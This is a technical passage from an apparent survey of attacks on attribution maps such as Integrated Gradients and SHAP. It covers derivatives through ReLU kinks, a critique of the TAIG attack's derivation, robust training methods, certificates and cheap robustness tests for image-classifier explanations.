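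$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((z - x)^2 - \sigma^2\big)\,S(z)\Big]$$

where $z$ is the noisy input. For $f$ at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives about −0.11. Automatic differentiation would return 0 for every noisy copy and so 0 for their average. The formula is less practical for a photograph, because estimates from random samples get very noisy when there are many features.

### The derivative of IG

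IG is a product of two factors that both depend on the input, $x_i - x'_i$ and the average gradient. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = \delta_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;+\; (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and all derivatives of $S$ are taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The extra factor $\alpha$ appears because moving the input by some amount moves a point partway along the line by only that fraction of it.

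For $f$ with a baseline of 0, completeness gives the right answer without any calculus. The attribution of the only feature is $f(x) - f(0)$, which is 1 for every $x$ above 1, so its derivative at $x = 2$ is 0. In the formula, the average gradient contributes 0.5. The remaining −0.5 comes from the kink at $x = 1$, halfway along the line. There the slope falls from 1 to 0, so the second derivative is an infinitely narrow spike with an area of −1. At $x = 2$ the line's points are $2\alpha$, which halves the spike's area in terms of $\alpha$, and the second term is

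$$2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \big(-\tfrac12\big) = -0.5$$

Automatic differentiation omits the spike, so it returns 0.5. This is worse than returning zero, because the user gets no warning that half the calculation is missing.

The software differentiates the numerical sum correctly. With four interpolation points, each in the middle of its interval, the computed attribution is $0.5x$ for $x$ between 1.6 and about 2.67. It climbs from 0.8 to 1.33, then jumps down to 0.67 when another point crosses the kink. The exact attribution is 1 throughout this range, so an optimiser that follows the slope of 0.5 is exploiting numerical error. Using more points makes the jumps smaller but leaves the slope between them at about 0.5.

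With softplus and $\beta = 10$, the second term at $x = 2$ is −0.49995 and the derivative is almost exactly 0. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's convergence result suggests, a large $\beta$ also leaves the attribution nearly unchanged. But a larger $\beta$ makes the spike narrower, so the interpolation points must be closer together to capture it. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ and 20 points at the right-hand ends of their intervals, one point lands on the kink and contributes −12.5, although the whole term should be −0.5. If the points are in the middle of their intervals, they all miss the spike and the second term is 0 again.

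Some attributions jump from one value to another and have no derivative at the jump. With the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(1, 1.01)$. At $(1.01, 1)$, automatic differentiation correctly returns 0 for the derivative of $x_1$'s attribution with respect to $x_2$, although a slight increase in $x_2$ would reduce that attribution to zero. The softplus version with $\beta = 100$ returns about −11, which is more useful for the search here because its sign indicates that increasing $x_2$ lowers the attribution.

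### The missing term in TAIG's derivation

Huang and Kong present their attack, TAIG, as an approximate gradient attack, but their argument has this problem. They start from completeness, which implies that the derivatives of all the attributions add up to the gradient of the score. They then differentiate IG with the product rule and set the second-derivative term to zero "because of the ReLU functions", which leaves only the average gradient.

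If that were right, the gradient at the input would equal the average gradient along the line in every ReLU network. No score could level off, and the gradient of $f$ at $x = 2$ would be 0.5, but it is 0. IG and the gradient would have the same sign at every pixel that isn't black, apart from numerical error, but Huang and Kong measured agreement for only 68% of values. The step is valid where the line crosses no kinks, as in the bias-free networks where IG equals gradient times input.

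They then replace the derivative of IG with the difference between two attributions, divided by a step $h$, and assume the attribution at the other point is zero. As we move back from $x = 2$, the attribution for $f$ reaches zero only at the baseline. So $h$ would have to be 2, and the result is again the average slope of 0.5.

The mistake doesn't affect TAIG's measured success, because TAIG only takes the sign of IG and never differentiates it. An attack that puts IG inside its loss must differentiate it, and on an unmodified ReLU network such an attack follows the incomplete derivative.

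### Time and memory

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats the original forward and backward passes together as one forward pass through a network twice as deep. Double backpropagation is then ordinary backpropagation through this deeper network. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, the whole procedure takes as long as four forward passes, or two gradient evaluations.

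For IG with $m$ points, each step of a search takes about $2m$ gradient evaluations. A ten-step attack with 30 points therefore takes about 600, compared with 300 for an attack that steps along IG and 10 for PGD. Stability tests need far more steps, and one with 30 points and 2,000 steps takes about 120,000 gradient evaluations per image.

This would be much worse if the program had to compute the full Hessian, which has about 23 billion entries for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. It doesn't, because the loss is a single number. If $v_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to attribution $i$, the search needs only

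$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = v_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha + \int_0^1 \alpha\sum_i v_i(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The inner sum is the Hessian multiplied by one vector, and a single double backpropagation computes it for all $j$ at once.

Memory is often the tighter limit. *Moonwalk* (2024) explains that backpropagation stores information for every layer, so its memory use grows in proportion to depth. With twice the depth and 30 points processed at once, it takes about 60 times as much memory as one raw gradient. Processing the points one at a time takes only the memory of a single point, but the $v_i$ depend on the complete attribution, so the program has to compute IG first and then go through the points again. This takes about $3m$ gradient evaluations in total.

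Smoothing an attribution multiplies the computation again. For the stability tests in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) averaged each attribution over 300 noisy copies of the image. With 30 points per copy, one step of a search on smoothed IG would take about 18,000 gradient evaluations.

### Training a network for stable IG

Robust training puts such a search inside every training step. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed an objective called IG-NORM. If $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, it minimises the average over the training data of

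$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x^{adv})\big\|_1$$

Here IG divides the change in the loss from the training image to an altered copy among the pixels. The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of absolute values, so contributions of 3 and −3 from two pixels cancel in the loss but add 6 to the penalty. Summing the signed contributions instead, with $\lambda = 1$, would give ordinary adversarial training, because by completeness they add up to the change in the loss. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, combines adversarial training with the penalty.

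Each training step first searches for the worst altered image by differentiating IG with respect to the pixels, then differentiates IG with respect to the network's weights. Chen and colleagues' published code uses seven search steps and, by default, only five interpolation points. That requires 35 double backpropagations for the search and five for the weights. The total is about 80 gradient evaluations per image, compared with eight for adversarial training with seven steps of PGD.

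To measure the result, they attacked the explanations of correctly classified test images and compared the maps before and after. The table shows the figures for a dataset of flower photographs. "Top features kept" is the share of the 1,000 most important features that were still in the top 1,000 after the attack.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Top features kept (%) | Rank correlation |
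|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76 | 0.00 | 8.12 | 0.498 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.82 | 41.91 | 55.87 | 0.778 |
| IG-NORM | 85.29 | 24.26 | 64.68 | 0.759 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35 | 47.06 | 66.33 | 0.797 |

Adversarial training doesn't compute attributions, but on this dataset it achieved about four fifths of the best improvement in the top features. Its share was 62% on a dataset of digits, 21% on one of clothing and 71% on one of traffic signs. Chen and colleagues call their own improvement consistent, but IG-NORM's rank correlation was slightly lower than adversarial training's on two of the four datasets.

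The optimisation also worked poorly. On MNIST digits, the ordinary loss had settled at about 1 when training stopped, while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training became very unstable in deeper networks. Chen and colleagues suspect that numerically unstable second derivatives are the cause. In networks with ReLUs, another reason would be that the second derivatives miss the kinks.

Wang and colleagues later compared IG-NORM with other training methods, with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how much an attack on the most important pixels changed the direction of each map, combined over four perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

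| Training | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy (%) | Change in gradient times input | Change in IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Smooth surface regularisation | 0.18 | 81.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial (PGD, 30 steps) | 0.24 | 82.9 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

IG-NORM had by far the most stable explanations, but the best network from several attempts was still wrong about half the time, even on its training images. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a network that ignores its input has a perfectly stable explanation. The result doesn't show how IG-NORM would compare with the others at the same accuracy.

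### Training without a search over attributions

Smooth surface regularisation is Wang and colleagues' own method. They reason that nearby images have similar gradients if the Hessian is small, so they penalise its largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest curvature in any direction. For a ReLU network they use a formula for the Hessian of the loss:

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

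Here $p$ contains the class probabilities and $W$ the gradients of all the logits. The matrix has as many rows as the image has values, but its largest eigenvalue equals that of a much smaller matrix with one row per class. For CIFAR-10 this means 10 rows instead of 3,072. Training doesn't require a search for an altered image, which explains the short training time.

The formula treats the network as linear up to the softmax, so it also leaves out the kinks. The experiment suggests that reducing the remaining curvature still helps. But computing $W$ normally takes one backward pass per class, so the method would be much slower with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

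*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids second derivatives by training on predictions. The method, ATEX, fine-tunes a copy of an existing network. It shifts each training image a short distance along its SmoothGrad map, then shifts the result at a right angle to the map. The copy is trained to give the final image the same prediction that the original network gave before the second shift. If predictions change only along the map, the gradient must point along it too, so the explanation stays the same except for its overall size.

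On images of clothing, an untargeted attack with a perturbation limit of 0.08 left a rank correlation of 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 with a softplus network. ATEX kept 70% of the most important features at the top, compared with 48% for the softplus network. The advantage was smaller on MNIST digits, and in one test there, with a limit of 0.02, the softplus network kept slightly more of its top features. Both datasets consist of small grey images, so these results are weak evidence about photographs.

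Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce stable attributions without any penalty term and with negligible extra computation. They explain this by a link between how sharply the loss curves as the weights change and how sharply it curves as the input changes. The benefit often doesn't extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. Softmax forces these weights to sum to one, which they prove limits the gain. Replacing softmax attention with a kernel-based version restored the benefit.

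### Certificates

A search that fails to change an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is stable, because a better search might succeed. Wang and Kong therefore tried to derive a guarantee. They average the attribution over all images within a radius $r$ of the input, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Two nearby images have overlapping neighbourhoods, and only the parts that don't overlap can make their averages differ. If $h$ is the averaged map, $M$ the largest possible size of an attribution, $V_S$ the volume of one neighbourhood and $V_U$ the volume of the parts that don't overlap, their lower limit on the cosine similarity of the two maps is

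$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2\,V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the maps point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Computing $T$ takes no second derivatives, so the method works with ReLU networks and full-size photographs. On ImageNet, with a perturbation of size 0.5, the method gave values from 0.26 to 0.30. Even 0.30 is a very weak guarantee, since it allows an angle of about 73 degrees between the maps. On MNIST, the best value for a network trained for stable attributions was 0.64.

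The limit isn't valid in general, either. It is always positive, which would mean no permitted change can reverse a map. Take a single feature with the score $|x|$, whose gradient is −1 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. With $r = 1$, the average gradient is −0.5 at $x = -0.5$ and 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. The two maps have a cosine similarity of −1, but the formula puts the similarity at 0.45 or more for a change of this size. The formula gives the similarity for a shift at a right angle to the original map, and a shift in the opposite direction lowers the similarity more. Wang and Kong attacked each MNIST test image 20 times, which gave 200,000 altered images for each setting, and found no violation of the limit. $T$ may therefore be a reasonable estimate for typical networks.

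They state that current attribution attacks and defences don't scale to large datasets, so they tested only an ordinarily trained network on ImageNet. This is consistent with the amount of computation needed to run a search inside training. Attacking individual photographs is manageable, since Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 per method and Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies each pixel separately by treating an attribution map as a segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label such as important or unimportant. It adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most frequent label for each pixel. An established theorem for classifiers then gives a radius around the image within which that label can't change. Per-pixel certificates are easier to interpret than one number for a whole map, and the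 method needs no derivatives.

### Which SHAP estimates can be differentiated

Sampled Shapley values are easier to differentiate than IG, although they take more computation. With a fixed baseline and a fixed set of coalitions, a permutation estimate is an average of score differences, $v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)$. Each score comes from running the network on an input that mixes image and baseline values. Its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the usual gradient if feature $j$ is present and zero if the baseline has replaced it. ReLUs cause no special problem because the calculation doesn't involve second derivatives.

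For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, both Shapley values equal half the minimum. Their derivatives are 1/2 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$, and automatic differentiation computes both correctly. It also works for KernelSHAP, because once the coalitions are fixed, the regression is a fixed weighted sum of scores.

Optimising a SHAP estimate with gradients turns every forward pass into a gradient evaluation. With 2,000 coalitions, one step takes 2,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 60 for IG with 30 points. The coalitions should stay the same during a search, since otherwise the estimate changes even when the image doesn't. The result should then be checked on a fresh set of coalitions, in case it only reflects sampling errors in the original set.

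Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT's multipliers, which are ratios of differences and can give a search a nonzero gradient without softplus. For example, a ReLU whose input is −1 for the reference and $z > 0$ for the image has the multiplier $z/(z + 1)$. At $z = 4$, the multiplier's derivative is $1/25$, although the ReLU's slope is constant there.

Several steps in other SHAP and LIME estimates can't be differentiated:

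- Dividing an image into superpixels, because a small change can suddenly move a pixel from one patch to another.
- Choosing coalitions or interactions based on earlier scores, as ShaplEIG and OddSHAP do.
- Running a decision tree, whose score is constant between thresholds.
- Ranking the features. Wang and Kong use cosine similarity as a substitute for rank correlation for this reason.

When such a step is unavoidable, or when the tester sees only scores and explanations, the tester can use gradient-free search instead. The program tries an altered input, computes its explanation and keeps the alteration if the explanation has changed more than before. Estimating a full gradient by changing one value at a time would take 150,529 explanations for a standard photograph. Random changes need fewer explanations but estimate the gradient much less accurately. With 2,000 forward passes per explanation,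 even 1,000 trials take two million passes.

### Cheaper tests

A tester can avoid much of this work by searching on an attribution that takes less compute, such as the gradient map. Each step then takes about two gradient evaluations, however many points IG uses. Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs, targeting only their gradient maps, and found that the IG maps also changed substantially. The SmoothGrad maps changed less.

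Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, do without a search altogether. Their test needs only predictions and explanations:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability for the image.
2. From a collection of images, take the one that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence.
3. Compute its explanation and select a share of the values with the highest positive attributions.
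4. Blend those values into the original image with a small weight, such as 3%.

The test requires one explanation to build the altered image and two more to measure the change. With IG at 30 points per explanation, it needs 90 gradient evaluations, plus the forward passes for choosing an image.

Pesce and colleagues tried it on ImageNet photographs from 500 classes and compared it with adding random noise. The table shows the results for Deep SHAP with a blending weight of 3%. Each cell gives the total absolute change in the attributions as a percentage of their original total size, with the result for noise in brackets.

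| Share of positive values blended in | ResNet-18 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 (15.1) | 25.9 (11.0) |
| 5% | 27.2 (29.1) | 54.2 (23.2) |
| 10% | 37.6 (35.4) | 71.9 (31.5) |
| 80% | 67.4 (53.5) | 120.5 (59.0) |

On the transformer, blending changed the explanations at least twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, noise changed them slightly more when few values were altered, so choosing an image from the runner-up class didn't help there. Blending also changed the prediction more. At 10%, ResNet-18's confidence moved by 1.06 percentage points with blending and 0.43 with noise, so part of the larger change in the explanations may reflect a real change in the output.

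A large change in this test shows that an explanation is fragile, but a small change is little evidence that it is robust, because an optimised search might still find an alteration that changes the explanation much more.
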